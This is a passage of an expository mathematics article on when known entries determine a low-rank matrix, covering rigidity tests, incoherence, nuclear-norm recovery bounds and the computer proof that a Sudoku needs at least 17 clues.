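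These algorithms return a solution of the highest possible rank, so it uses extra dimensions if any solution does. So and Ye prove that, in a connected network, this solution satisfies Y = XᵀX exactly when no other arrangement in the plane or in any higher dimension fits the measured distances. The positions in X are then the unique completion.

If the answer does use extra dimensions, the completion in the plane may still be unique. So and Ye give an example with anchors at (0, 1.4), (−1, 0) and (1, 0) and two other nodes at (0, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.7). The known distances are those from the first node to the second and third anchors, from the second node to the first and third anchors, and between the two nodes. In the plane, the distances to the anchors leave two possible positions for each node, and only one of the four combinations gives the right distance between the nodes. In three dimensions,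 however, the second node can move to its other possible position while the first rotates out of the plane until the distance between them is right again. The method therefore can't certify this network, although it certifies others with the same graph but different positions. According to *Phase Retrieval via Sensor Network Localization* (2018), trilateration networks never have this problem.

Extra dimensions can also help methods that start from a guess and adjust the positions step by step to fit the distances better. *Sensor network localization has a benign landscape after low-dimensional relaxation* (2025) proves that such a search can get stuck at a wrong arrangement even when all the distances are known, for example with seven points in five dimensions. For n points in ℓ dimensions, allowing on the order of ℓ + √(ℓn) dimensions during the search prevents this. Numerical experiments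 suggest that one extra dimension may be enough, but this is a conjecture.

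## Which patterns of known entries fix a low-rank matrix

The known entries determine a rank-one matrix without zeros if their graph is connected. For rank two and above, connectedness is not enough, and the problem becomes more like locating points from the distances between them.

The *rank* of a matrix is the number of independent patterns from which every row can be mixed. This matrix has rank two:

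```
1  2  1  1
1  1  2  3
2  3  3  4
3  4  5  7
```

The third row is the sum of the first two, and the fourth is the first plus twice the second. The rows can't all be multiples of a single pattern, because the first two aren't multiples of each other.

In a typical m × n matrix of rank r, the first r rows can contain any numbers, which makes rn free values. Each of the other m − r rows is a mixture of these, described by r weights. The number of degrees of freedom is therefore

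rn + r(m − r) = r(m + n − r).

This gives 12 for the 4 × 4 matrix above and 396 for a 100 × 100 matrix of rank two, which has 10,000 entries.

*The Algebraic Combinatorial Approach for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (Király, Theran and Tomioka, 2012) shows that every row and column of a rank-r matrix needs at least r known entries, since fewer can't determine the r weights that define it. The graph of known entries must also stay connected after the removal of any r − 1 edges. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient.

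### Testing a pattern at a random point

*Uniqueness of Low-Rank Matrix Completion by Rigidity Theory* adapts the velocity test for rigid networks to matrices, with inner products in place of distances. Each row i gets a vector aᵢ and each column j a vector bⱼ, both of r numbers, chosen so that the entry in row i and column j is the inner product aᵢ · bⱼ. For the matrix above, we can take a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0, 1), a₃ = (1, 1) and a₄ = (1, 2), and let bⱼ be the top two numbers of column j.

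Now let the vectors move, with velocities ȧᵢ and ḃⱼ. At the first instant, the entry in row i and column j stays the same if

aᵢ · ḃⱼ + bⱼ · ȧᵢ = 0.

Each known entry gives one such equation, and the coefficients of these equations form the *completion matrix*. Some movements change no entry, because we can transform the row vectors by any invertible r × r matrix and cancel the effect by applying its inverse to the column vectors. These trivial movements have r² degrees of freedom. The pattern is *locally completable* if the equations allow no other movements, in which case the completion matrix has rank r(m + n) − r², which is again r(m + n − r). As with distances, we can compute the rank using random vectors, so we don't need to know the missing entries.

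Suppose that the four diagonal entries of the example are missing, which leaves 12 known entries. Holding a₁ and a₂ still removes the four trivial degrees of freedom. Columns 3 and 4 have known entries in both of the first two rows, so b₃ and b₄ can't move either. Four more known entries restrict the other velocities:

- row 2, column 1 gives ḃ₁ = (p, 0)
- row 1, column 2 gives ḃ₂ = (0, q)
- row 3, column 4 gives ȧ₃ = s(3, −1), which is perpendicular to b₄ = (1, 3)
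- row 4, column 3 gives ȧ₄ = t(2, −1), which is perpendicular to b₃ = (1, 2)

The last four known entries, where rows 3 and 4 meet columns 1 and 2, require

p + 2s = 0, q + 5s = 0, p + t = 0 and 2q + 3t = 0.

The first three equations give p = −2s, q = −5s and t = 2s. Substituting these into the fourth gives −4s = 0, so all four variables are zero and the pattern is locally completable.

The same equations also give a test for individual entries. Király and colleagues prove that a missing entry of a typical matrix has only finitely many possible values exactly when its equation is a combination of the equations for the known entries. Some entries may pass this test even if the matrix as a whole has infinitely many completions.

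### Finitely many completions, or only one

Local completability rules out a gradual change but not a jump to a different completion, like the triangle that folds over. In a matrix of rank two, every 3 × 3 block has determinant zero. Let w and x be the first two missing diagonal entries. The block with rows 1, 2, 3 and columns 1, 2, 4 and the block with rows 1, 2, 4 and columns 1, 2, 3 then give

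w = (2x − 7)/(4x − 9) and w = (3x − 6)/(5x − 8).

These agree only if x² = 1. Setting x = 1 gives the true diagonal (1, 1, 3, 7). Setting x = −1 gives the diagonal (9/13, −1, 23/7, 31/5), and the resulting matrix also has rank two.

Suppose instead that the four central entries are missing, so the 12 known entries form a frame around the edge. Each missing entry now belongs to a 3 × 3 block whose other eight entries are known, so its equation has only one root. For the entry in row 2 and column 2, rows 1, 2, 4 and columns 1, 2, 4 give 4x − 4 = 0. The frame has a unique completion, although it has the same number of known entries as the pattern with the missing diagonal. In a 100 × 100 matrix, a frame uses 396 entries, the smallest number possible.

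Király and colleagues turn this into a procedure for any rank. If a block of r + 1 rows and r + 1 columns lacks only one entry, we calculate that entry, treat it as known and look for another such block. A pattern that we can fill completely in this way has a unique completion.

Special values can cause exceptions, as they did with distances. The 4 in 4x − 4 is the determinant of the four corner entries, 1 × 7 − 1 × 3. If it were zero, that block would not constrain x. Király and colleagues prove that for generic matrices, the pattern and the rank alone determine whether an entry has finitely many possible values. The same two facts determine whether it has exactly one, but only if complex values are allowed. The number of *real* completions can differ between two generic matrices with the same pattern. Garamvölgyi and colleagues mention a pattern that determines some generic real symmetric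 matrices of rank two but not others.

The random test has no equally simple counterpart for uniqueness, but two other tests can sometimes prove it. Garamvölgyi and colleagues show that, for rank two or more, a pattern determines a generic matrix if it stays locally completable when any one row or column is removed. The second test uses *stresses*, which are weights on the known entries that make their velocity equations cancel. We write these weights into an m × n matrix, with zeros for the missing entries. Király and colleagues prove that the completion is unique if the pattern is locally completable and some stress gives this matrix rank min(m, n) − r. Failing both tests doesn't show that there is a second completion, because the frame fails them even though its completion is unique. The frame stops being locally completable if we remove its top row, and it has no redundant equations,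 so all its stresses are zero.

### Enough entries in the wrong places

A 5 × 5 matrix of rank two has 16 degrees of freedom, but 16 known entries don't determine it if they fill a 4 × 4 block. The block has only 12 degrees of freedom, so four of its entries are redundant, and we know nothing about the fifth row or column. In a matrix of rank r, a block with a rows and b columns, where a and b are at least r, can contain at most r(a + b − r) entries that aren't redundant.

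For distances in the plane, Laman's similar count is exact. For matrices of rank two, a pattern can satisfy the count in every block and still fail. Király and colleagues give this example, where each 1 marks a known entry:

```
1  1  1  ·  ·
1  1  1  ·  ·
1  1  ·  1  1
·  ·  1  1  1
·  ·  1  1  1
```

A 5 × 5 matrix of rank 2 has 16 degrees of freedom. If the known entries are those in the top left and bottom right 3 × 3 blocks, except the central entry the blocks share, there are 16 of them, with at least three in every row and column. But each block determines the central entry, and the two values must agree, so one of the known entries is redundant. That leaves 15 independent entries for 16 degrees of freedom, so there are infinitely many completions.

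Brakensiek, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Rigidity matroids and linear algebraic matroids with applications to matrix completion*, show that the block count is exact if and only if the rank is one, or the number of rows or the number of columns exceeds the rank by at most two. For rank two, the smallest size at which the count can fail is therefore 5 × 5.

### An exact condition for rank two

Bernstein (2016), in *Completion of tree metrics and rank 2 matrices*, found a condition that does identify all redundancy in rank two. A *loop* is a closed route through known entries that moves alternately along a row and along a column. The known entries are free of redundancy exactly when they can be coloured red and blue so that no loop has a single colour and no loop alternates between the two. Bernstein states the condition in terms of arrows on the graph, which is equivalent for a rectangular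 matrix. If the entries are free of redundancy and there are 2(m + n − 2) of them, as many as the degrees of freedom, a generic matrix has only finitely many completions.

This colouring works for the 4 × 4 pattern with the missing diagonal:

```
·  R  R  R
R  ·  R  B
B  R  ·  B
B  R  B  ·
```

The frame also has such a colouring, so the condition can't distinguish one completion from two.

A colouring is easy to check but may be hard to find. Brakensiek and colleagues know of no polynomial-time algorithm that decides whether one exists, and no general way to give a quickly checkable proof that none does. The random test avoids this difficulty in practice. Full rank at a single point proves that none of the entries is redundant, while a lower rank could in principle result from an unlucky choice of point.

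Bernstein's proof uses tropical geometry, which replaces polynomial equations with piecewise linear ones. Brakensiek and colleagues give an elementary proof that a valid colouring rules out redundancy, and Tyomkyn's *On plane rigidity matroids* (2026) extends this proof to the analogous problem for skew-symmetric matrices. The converse, that every pattern without redundancy has a valid colouring, still has no combinatorial proof. Tyomkyn also proves that, in rank two, a connected pattern with exactly three known entries in every row and column has no redundancy unless it is a full 3 × 3 block.

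There is still no general counterpart to Bernstein's theorem for rank three and above. Brakensiek and colleagues have a conjecture that would cover every rank. They have also proved a description, with an efficient algorithm, for matrices whose number of rows or columns exceeds the rank by at most three. *Geometry of low nonnegative rank matrix completion* (2026) still cites Bernstein's result as the characterization for rank two. No exact condition for a *unique* completion is known, even for rank two.

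### Conditions that guarantee a unique completion

Without an exact condition, one can still look for simple sufficient conditions, and Garamvölgyi and colleagues have one for positive semidefinite matrices, in which entry (i, j) is the inner product of the vectors for i and j. These matrices are symmetric, so a missing off-diagonal value appears twice, and its equation can be quadratic. *Uniqueness of Low-Rank Matrix Completion by Rigidity Theory* gives a rank-two example with rows (1, 2, ?), (2, 5, 8) and (?, 8, 13), where the missing value can be 3 or 3.4.

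Garamvölgyi and colleagues prove that if n is large enough, knowing any (n + d + 1)/2 or more entries in every row determines a generic n × n positive semidefinite matrix of rank d. For n = 1,000,000 and d = 2, this means 500,002 entries per row. For n = 100 the formula gives 52, but the proof for rank two only covers matrices with more than 400,000 rows. They suspect that the result also holds for much smaller matrices.

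The requirement is so high because it has to be sufficient wherever the known entries are, and that takes about half of each row. Suppose we divide the n vectors into two equal groups and know only the inner products between vectors in different groups. Every row then has n/2 known entries. But doubling every vector in the first group and halving every vector in the second leaves these entries unchanged while changing the inner products within each group.

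For rectangular matrices, Garamvölgyi and colleagues use connectivity instead. They show that a pattern determines a generic matrix of rank d if its graph stays connected after the removal of any set of fewer than k rows and columns, where k depends only on d. Their proof gives a k of about 200,000d³, or 1.6 million for rank two, so the result is mainly theoretical for now. They conjecture that a connectivity of 2d², or eight for rank two, is enough for local completability. Neither the theorem nor the conjecture comes with a method for calculating the missing entries.

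Cosse (2026), in *Infinite families of graphs and stable completion of arbitrary matrices, Part I*, instead designs patterns that make the calculation possible. For rank two, the known entries form a closed path that reaches every row and column of the grid, perhaps after the rows and columns are reordered. The simplest such path is the frame around the edge of the grid. If the path has inward corners, one fills in the matrix a rectangle at a time, using 3 × 3 determinants. Cosse describes similar families for every fixed rank.

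Cosse's method is also stable, meaning that small errors in the known entries cause only limited errors in the others. It recovers the matrix with the *sum-of-squares hierarchy*, a sequence of increasingly large semidefinite programs. "Arbitrary" in the title means that the matrix's information need not be spread evenly over its rows and columns, as results for random entries usually require. The proof still assumes generic entries, so that the determinants depend on the missing entry. The programs can also be very large. At level t, the size is on the order of (mn)ᵗ, and the level needed can grow with the number of steps in the path. For a 100 × 100 matrix, the size at level three is about 10¹².

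## How many randomly chosen entries recover a low-rank matrix

A frame of known entries determines a generic matrix of rank two, but we often can't choose which entries we know. Suppose we know each entry of an n × n matrix with probability p, independently of the others. The expected number of known entries is then n²p.

Some low-rank matrices can't be reliably recovered even from a large random sample of their entries. For example, a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix that is zero except for a single 1 in the top right corner has rank one. If we know a random 5% of its entries, there is a 95% chance that they are all zero, and we then can't distinguish the matrix from one made up entirely of zeros. *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization*, by Emmanuel Candès and Benjamin Recht, starts from this example and notes that even a random 90% of the entries would miss the 1 a tenth of the time.

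Candès and Plan (2009) point out in *Matrix Completion with Noise* that a matrix whose only nonzero row is the first is similarly hard to recover. If the matrix has 100 columns, a random sample of 95% of its entries includes the whole first row less than 1% of the time.

### Incoherence

We can write any matrix of rank r as a sum of r patterns,

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ.

The u's are perpendicular vectors of length one, and so are the v's. The positive numbers σ are the *singular values*, which give the strength of each pattern.

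Let U be the n × r matrix whose columns are the u's. The squared length of its i-th row is the *leverage* of row i of M. The n leverages add up to r, because each u has length one, so their average is r/n. The v's give the leverages of the columns in the same way. *Incoherence* compares the largest leverage with the average:

μ = (n/r) × the largest leverage of any row or column.

The smallest possible value is 1, when all the leverages are equal. No leverage can exceed 1, so the largest possible value is n/r.

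For the matrix with a single nonzero entry, u is 1 in the first position and 0 elsewhere. The first row has leverage 1, so μ = n = 1,000. If every entry is 1, each coordinate of u and v is 1/√n, so every leverage is 1/n and μ = 1. The earlier 3 × 3 example with rows (1, 2, 3), (2, 4, 6) and (4, 8, 12) lies in between. Its rows are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, so their leverages are 1/21, 4/21 and 16/21. The largest column leverage is 9/14, which is smaller than 16/21, so μ = 3 × 16/21, or about 2.3.

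The singular values don't enter the formula, so a faint pattern can raise μ as much as a strong one. A row that is not a linear combination of the other rows always has leverage 1, and one such row in a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of rank five makes μ = 200. Candès and Recht show that if the patterns point in random directions, μ very likely stays below a fixed constant once r is at least ln n, and grows at most in proportion to (ln n)/r for smaller ranks.

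### Minimizing the nuclear norm

Finding the lowest-rank matrix that fits the known entries, an obvious way to fill in the rest, is NP-hard. *The Power of Convex Relaxation* (Candès and Tao, 2009) reports that no known algorithm solves this problem in practical time once n reaches about 10.

The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values, and the *nuclear norm* is their sum. Maryam Fazel proposed minimizing the nuclear norm instead of the rank, and Candès and Recht later proved that this often recovers the true matrix exactly. Because the nuclear norm is convex, semidefinite programming can minimize it efficiently.

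The two problems are related because the matrices with nuclear norm at most 1 form the smallest convex set that contains every rank-one matrix with spectral norm at most 1. Its extreme points therefore have rank one. Minimizing the nuclear norm amounts to enlarging this set until it first touches a matrix that fits the known entries, and that matrix often has low rank.

Suppose we know three entries of a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, x). The matrix has rank one if x = 1, and its nuclear norm is then 2. Every other x gives a larger value, such as 2.24 for x = 0 and 3 for x = 2, so minimizing the nuclear norm recovers the rank-one matrix.

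Minimizing the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values, fails for the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, x), where x is unknown. The only rank-one completion has x = 4, with singular values 5 and 0. But x = 1 gives singular values 3 and 1, whose sum is 4 rather than 5, so the method fills in the wrong number. The theorems about random entries show that such failures become very unlikely when enough entries are known.

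### How a dual certificate works

To prove that M has the smallest nuclear norm of all the matrices that fit, we can use a *dual certificate*. This is a matrix Y that is zero wherever the entry of M is unknown. Suppose M is the 3 × 3 matrix of ones and we don't know its bottom right entry. Here is a certificate:

```
1/4  1/4  1/2
1/4  1/4  1/2
1/2  1/2   0
```

For any matrix X, let ⟨Y, X⟩ be the sum of the products of matching entries of Y and X. This sum is at most the largest singular value of Y times the nuclear norm of X. Since the largest singular value of Y is 1, the nuclear norm of X is at least ⟨Y, X⟩.

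Y is zero at the missing entry, so ⟨Y, X⟩ is the same for every X that fits the known entries. This value is the sum of the entries of Y, which is 3. Every completion therefore has a nuclear norm of at least 3, and the matrix of ones has a nuclear norm of exactly 3.

The certificate also proves that every other completion has a nuclear norm greater than 3. The other singular values of Y are 1/2 and 0, both less than 1, so changing the missing entry by t raises the nuclear norm by at least |t|/3.

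For a general matrix, Candès and Recht require Y to have the form UVᵀ + W, where U contains the u's and V contains the v's. The rows and columns of W must be perpendicular to the patterns of M, and the largest singular value of W must be below 1. The known entries must also pass the velocity test for local completability at M. If Y and the known entries meet these conditions, M is the only minimizer.

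The only minimizer of the nuclear norm may not be the only completion of rank r, because another matrix of that rank could fit the known entries and have a larger nuclear norm. Balcan and colleagues announced in 2018 that on the order of μrn log n random entries rule this out among matrices with the same bound on μ. They later withdrew the claim because of a problem in the proof, according to Hariri's *Optimal Matrix Completion* (2026).

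### The golfing scheme

A certificate depends on the patterns of M, which we don't know in advance, but the proofs only have to show that one very probably exists. The matrix UVᵀ would qualify, except that it usually isn't zero at the unknown entries. David Gross introduced the *golfing scheme*, which approaches UVᵀ in steps. Recht's *A Simpler Approach to Matrix Completion* (2009) applied it to random entries.

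To construct Y, we divide the known entries at random into batches of q. We start with Y = 0, so the error is all of UVᵀ. We copy the error at the positions in the first batch, put zeros everywhere else, and multiply by n²/q. The average of this matrix over all possible batches is the error, so adding the matrix to Y should bring Y closer to the target. We then compute the new error, ignoring the part of Y perpendicular to the patterns, and repeat with the next batch.

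With high probability, each step at least halves the error. For n = 1,000, six batches are enough for Recht's proof. The perpendicular parts that were set aside make up W, which stays below 1/2 in total because they shrink along with the error. The final Y is not quite exact, but the slack makes up for the remaining error.

Incoherence matters here because most batches would miss an error concentrated in a few entries, and the rest would greatly exaggerate it. Each step also needs a fresh batch, since the error after the first step depends on which entries were in the first batch. Using fresh batches keeps the proof simple but wastes entries. Each batch needs on the order of μrn log n entries, and the number of batches grows like log n, so the total is on the order of μrn log² n.

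### How the bounds improved

The first theorem, by Candès and Recht, required on the order of n^1.2 r log n entries for small ranks, or n^1.25 r log n for any rank. Candès and Tao replaced the extra power of n with logarithms, but they assumed *strong incoherence*, which also limits the entries of UVᵀ and the overlap between different rows of U. Recht reduced the logarithms to log² n and weakened this assumption to a limit on the entries of UVᵀ. In Hariri's account, Yudong Chen removed that limit in 2015, and Ding and Chen replaced one factor of log n with log(μr) in 2020. Hariri removed the log(μr), the last extra factor, in November 2026.

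| Result | Entries needed, up to a constant | Value for n = 1,000, r = 5, μ = 1, without the constant |
|---|---|---|
| Candès and Recht, 2008 | μ n^1.2 r ln n | 138,000 |
| Candès and Tao, 2009 | μ² n r ln⁶ n, with μ for strong incoherence | 543 million |
| Chen, 2015 | μ n r ln² n | 239,000 |
| Ding and Chen, 2020 | μ n r ln n ln(μr) | 55,600 |
| Hariri, 2026 | μ n r ln n | 34,500 |

The 2009 result appears worse than the earlier one at this size. Ignoring constants, n ln⁶ n only drops below n^1.2 ln n when n is around 10⁵². These theorems describe how the required number of entries grows, and they can be a poor guide for matrices of ordinary size.

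Hariri also builds the certificate in steps, five for n = 1,000, but uses all the known entries in each one. Ding and Chen had reused the entries too, but only after a first stage with separate batches, and that stage introduced the factor log(μr). Reuse is hard to analyse because the same entry can affect every step. Hariri expands the result into a large sum, groups the terms by which entries recur, and shows that incoherence limits the size of each group.

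For any fixed matrix of rank r with incoherence at most μ, Hariri proves that nuclear-norm minimization returns exactly that matrix with probability at least 1 − (2n)⁻³, if the expected number of known entries is at least

C μ r n ln(2n)

for a certain constant C. In the other direction, suppose that r is at most n/4, p is at most 1/2 and the expected number is no more than (μrn ln n)/16. Then every method, including randomized ones, fails on some matrix of this kind with a probability of at least almost 1/2. Together, the two results fix the growth rate at μrn log n, as long as μr log n is small compared with n.

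The proof checker Lean has verified both proofs. Hariri developed them with GPT 6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, and says the models worked out many of the arguments.

### The missed row

The logarithm arises because a random sample can miss entire rows. In a rank-one matrix, we can't find a row's factor if we know none of its entries. Like the isolated claims in a random graph, the last missed rows disappear only when the average row has about ln n known entries, or about n ln n in the whole matrix.

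The role of the rank can be seen in a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with five 200 × 200 blocks along the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Each row of a block is either all 1 or all −1. The matrix has rank five, and every leverage is 1/200, so μ = 1. The zeros in a row don't depend on the row's sign. If we know none of its 200 nonzero entries, we can reverse the sign without changing the rank, μ or any known entry, so no method can do better than guess.

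To expect fewer than about one such row, we need 200p to be at least ln 1,000. So p must be at least about 3.5%, which means revealing about 34,500 entries, or rn ln n. If each row has only n/(μr) nonzero entries, the same calculation gives μrn ln n.

Candès and Tao used an earlier version of this argument in 2009. Under their theorem, the sample fails with a given probability to distinguish certain pairs of matrices fixed in advance. Hariri gives a counterexample with 4 × 4 matrices, where p is 1/4 and any two permitted matrices differ in at least four entries. The sample misses all of these entries with probability at most (3/4)⁴, or about 32%, but the theorem gives 40%. The theorem fails here because the second matrix depends on which row the sample misses. Hariri avoids this problem by choosing the signs at random and averaging over them, which shows that every method often fails on at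 least one choice of signs.

The lower bound applies to the worst matrix for a given μ, and others may need fewer entries. When μr is large, the matrices in Hariri's proof are mostly zeros, so they are far from generic. Whether a generic matrix has finitely many completions depends only on its rank and the pattern of known entries, not on μ. But nuclear-norm minimization can still return the wrong completion, as it did with the rows (1, 2) and (2, x).

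### What the constant hides

A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of rank five has 1,000,000 entries and 9,975 degrees of freedom. The formula rn ln n gives about 34,500 entries, which is 3.5% of the total and about 3.5 per degree of freedom, but this figure leaves out μ and the constant.

The constant in Hariri's proof is 2³⁸, or about 275 billion. For this matrix, even with μ = 1, the theorem requires about 10¹⁶ known entries, far more than the matrix has. At rank five, the required number is smaller than the total number of entries only if the matrix has at least about 44 trillion rows. Recht's constant is only 32, but his bound includes a factor of log² n. It still requires more than 18 million entries here, and it falls below the total number of entries only for matrices with at least 41,000 rows.

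The lower bound is also weak at this size. With its constant of 1/16, it shows only that about 2,160 entries are too few, while counting degrees of freedom already rules out anything below 9,975. The bound is stronger when μ is large, reaching about 21,600 entries for μ = 10.

For a typical matrix, we can get a better estimate from the rule that every row and column needs at least r known entries. With 9,975 random entries, about 58 of the 2,000 rows and columns have fewer than the required five. With 15,000, one or two still do. We need about 20,000 for a 97% chance that none does. A well-chosen pattern can work with 9,975 entries, so random placement roughly doubles the number needed just to meet this requirement, whatever method we use to fill in the rest.

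### Noise and approximately low rank

Measured entries usually contain errors, so no matrix of low rank may fit them exactly. Candès and Plan therefore look for the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm among those that fit to within a tolerance δ. Here δ is an upper limit on the total noise, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared errors in the known entries. Under essentially the same conditions that guarantee exact recovery without noise, they prove that the total error of the completed matrix, measured in the same way, is at most

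4δ√((2 + p)n/p) + 2δ.

The error is therefore at most proportional to the noise, so small errors in the known entries can't cause a sudden jump to a very different completion.

The method is far more accurate than this formula suggests. In one experiment, Candès and Plan used matrices of rank two, revealed 20% of the entries and added random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The typical error per entry was 0.99 for n = 100, 0.61 for n = 200, 0.34 for n = 500 and 0.24 for n = 1,000. For n = 1,000, the formula guarantees only an error below about 190, partly because it also covers noise chosen by an adversary.

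An error of 0.24 is also much smaller than the typical error of 1 that would come from reading all the noisy entries and taking them at face value. The completed matrix is more accurate because there are about 50 known entries for each of its 3,996 degrees of freedom, and the errors in those entries partly cancel. If the combinations of rows and columns that the patterns use were known in advance, the typical error would be about 0.14.

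The same theorem covers matrices that have only approximately low rank. If M is the sum of a low-rank matrix and a small remainder, we can treat the remainder as noise, since the theorem allows noise of any kind up to the limit δ. The method then finds a matrix close to the low-rank part. It can't recover the remainder at the missing entries, because neither the known entries nor the low-rank assumption contains any information about it there.

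This matters most when a table is regular apart from a few exceptions. If one entry of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of rank five is changed by a large amount, the matrix typically becomes rank six. The row with the exception is no longer a linear combination of the other rows, so its leverage is 1 and μ rises to about 167. If the exceptional entry is missing, the method fills in the value that would have been there without the exception, and knowing more of the other entries only brings the estimate closer to that wrong value.

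### Faster methods that need to know the rank

Minimizing the nuclear norm can be slow. For n = 1,000, the semidefinite program contains an unknown matrix with 2,000 rows and columns. *Nonconvex* methods store only the r patterns and adjust them step by step. If 200,000 entries of a matrix of rank five are known, one step takes on the order of a million operations. But these methods can get stuck, and until recently the proofs that they succeed required many more known entries. A theorem for one such method requires on the order of μκ⁶nr² log² n entries, where κ is the largest singular value divided by the smallest nonzero one.

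In *Near-Optimal Nonconvex Matrix Completion*, Cai, Lu and You (2026) prove much smaller bounds on the number of entries two such methods need. *Riemannian gradient descent* moves downhill along the surface of rank-r matrices, and each step reduces the error to at most 3/8 of its previous size. It needs on the order of μnr log n log(nκ) entries. *Riemannian Gauss–Newton* solves a least-squares problem at each step, and eventually each step doubles the number of correct digits. It needs on the order of μnr log n log(2μrκ) entries.

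The improvement depends partly on a better starting point. The usual start sets the unknown entries to zero, divides the known ones by p and keeps the r strongest patterns. The resulting random errors are proportional to the strongest pattern, so they can hide the weakest. Cai and colleagues prove that for some matrices this start needs a number of entries proportional to κ². They instead estimate the strong patterns first, subtract them from the known entries and look for weaker patterns in the remainder, lowering the threshold by a factor of four each round. For n = 1,000 and κ = 100, this replaces a factor of 10,000 with one of about 12 for gradient descent, ignoring constants.

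These bounds are still higher than Hariri's by a logarithmic factor, and the methods require the rank in advance. Nuclear-norm minimization doesn't need the rank, and Hariri's bound for it doesn't depend on κ.

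## The proof that a Sudoku needs at least 17 clues

The theorems about random matrix entries give no useful minimum for tables of ordinary size, but the exact minimum for a 9 × 9 Sudoku is known to be 17 clues. McGuire and colleagues proved with a year-long computer search that no set of 16 clues determines a completed grid. Fewer clues can't determine one either, because adding correct clues would then produce a 16-clue puzzle with exactly one solution. Seventeen clues can be enough, since collectors already had thousands of 17-clue puzzles with exactly one solution.

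Some grids provably need at least 18 clues, and few are known to need only 17. Gordon Royle, a mathematician at the University of Western Australia, collected 49,151 essentially different 17-clue puzzles. Their solutions include 46,294 different grids, counting grids that are rearrangements of one another as one. Counted the same way, there are about 5.5 billion grids in total, so only about one in 118,000 is known to have a 17-clue puzzle.

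### Unavoidable sets

McGuire and colleagues explain the idea with two groups of cells in a completed grid. Here are its top six rows, with dots for the digits that don't matter:

```
9 · · | · 5 · | · · ·
5 · · | · 9 · | · · ·
· · · | · · · | · · ·
------+-------+------
· · · | · · 7 | · 1 ·
· · · | · · 2 | · 7 ·
· · · | · · 1 | · 2 ·
```

In the top two rows, the first column has a 9 above a 5, and the fifth column has a 5 above a 9. If we swap the 9s and 5s in these four cells, every row, column and block still contains each digit once, so the result is a second valid grid. Any puzzle with the original grid as its only solution must therefore have a clue in at least one of the four cells.

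The exchange works because the four cells lie in only two blocks, and within each block a 9 and a 5 swap places. If the cells lay in four different blocks, each block would end up with two copies of one digit.

Larger groups of cells can have the same property. In rows 4 to 6, the sixth column contains 7, 2 and 1, and the eighth contains 1, 7 and 2. Swapping the two entries in each row changes six cells and gives another valid grid.

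An *unavoidable set* is a group of cells in a completed grid that we can't clear without creating a second solution. A set of clues has a unique completion exactly when it includes at least one cell from every unavoidable set. The proof has two parts:

- Suppose the clues miss an unavoidable set. Clearing that set leaves a puzzle with at least two solutions. All the clues are still in that puzzle, so both solutions fit them.
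- Suppose instead that the clues allow a second solution. The cells where the two solutions differ form an unavoidable set, because clearing them leaves a puzzle that both solutions fit. No clue can be in this set, because both solutions agree with every clue.

A *hitting set* is a set of cells that includes at least one member of every set in a collection. The minimum number of clues for a given grid is therefore the size of the smallest hitting set for its unavoidable sets.

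### Seven clues, and the difficulty with eight

If two digits are missing from the clues, exchanging them in the solution gives a second solution, as in 4 × 4 Sudoku. Seven clues are therefore never enough, because they leave at least two of the nine digits missing. Equivalently, the 18 cells that hold any two digits form an unavoidable set, and seven clues always miss at least one of these 36 sets.

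Eight clues with eight different digits hit all 36 sets, so this argument doesn't rule them out. Ruling them out would require other unavoidable sets, which vary from grid to grid. McGuire and colleagues know of no proof by hand that eight clues are always too few.

They do note that some grids are easy to settle. Suppose three rows contain the following nine cells:

```
1 · · | 2 · · | 3 · ·
2 · · | 3 · · | 1 · ·
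3 · · | 1 · · | 2 · ·
```

At least two of the nine cells must be clues. If the only clue among them is a 1, for example, we can exchange the 2s and 3s in these cells to get a second solution. The grid's other 18 cells containing 1, 2 or 3 are all in different rows and columns from these nine, so the same argument applies to them separately, and they also need at least two clues. At least five of the digits from 4 to 9 must also appear as clues, for a total of at least nine. But most of this argument depends on the pattern, so it doesn't help with grids that lack it.

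In 2008 a 17-year-old entered Germany's national science competition for high-school students with a claimed proof that 16 clues are never enough, and later published it. The mathematician Sascha Kurz then found a gap in the proof that McGuire and colleagues consider very difficult, and perhaps impossible, to fill.

### From 10²¹ grids to 5.5 billion

There are 6,670,903,752,021,072,936,960 completed grids, far too many to search one by one, but many can be turned into one another. We can relabel the digits in 9! = 362,880 ways. We can also reorder the three rows within a band of blocks, reorder the bands, do the same with columns, and reflect the grid across its diagonal, which together give 3,359,232 rearrangements. If a grid has a 16-clue puzzle, making the same changes to the clues gives a 16-clue puzzle for the new grid, so we only need to search one grid from each set of equivalent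 grids.

Multiplying the two numbers gives about 1.22 trillion ways to transform a grid. Dividing the number of grids by this figure gives almost the right number of types. The result is about 280,000 too low because 560,151 types have some symmetry, which means that some transformations leave their grids unchanged and these types contain fewer grids. Ed Russell and Frazer Jarvis found the exact number, 5,472,730,538, in 2006. They used Burnside's lemma, by which the number of types equals the average number of grids that a transformation leaves unchanged.

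The search also required a list of these grids. Glenn Fowler had written a program that generates one grid of each type, and had devised a way to compress the list from 418 gigabytes to less than six, so McGuire and colleagues could store it on a DVD.

### Searching one grid

There are about 3.4 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose 16 cells out of 81. The solver that McGuire and colleagues used can test about 50,000 sets of 16 clues per second, so testing all of them would take more than 20,000 years for a single grid. Their program, *checker*, instead searches a grid in three steps.

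1. It finds the unavoidable sets with at most 12 cells. It does this by comparing the grid with a list of 525 patterns, most of which can appear in many positions. A typical grid has about 360 such sets, although some have fewer than 200 and others have as many as 500.
2. It lists every choice of 16 cells that hits all these sets.
3. It runs each of these candidates through the solver to see whether it has a second solution.

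Leaving out the larger unavoidable sets can't cause the program to miss a 16-clue puzzle, because a valid puzzle has a clue in every unavoidable set, including all the small ones. The omission lets through some candidates with more than one solution, but the solver rejects them. McGuire and colleagues tried adding the sets with 13 cells, but the running time barely changed.

The second step takes about 95% of the time. The program starts with a small unavoidable set and tries each of its cells as the first clue. It then takes a set that this clue doesn't hit, tries each of its cells as the second clue, and so on. If fewer than 16 clues hit every set, the program adds the remaining clues in all possible ways.

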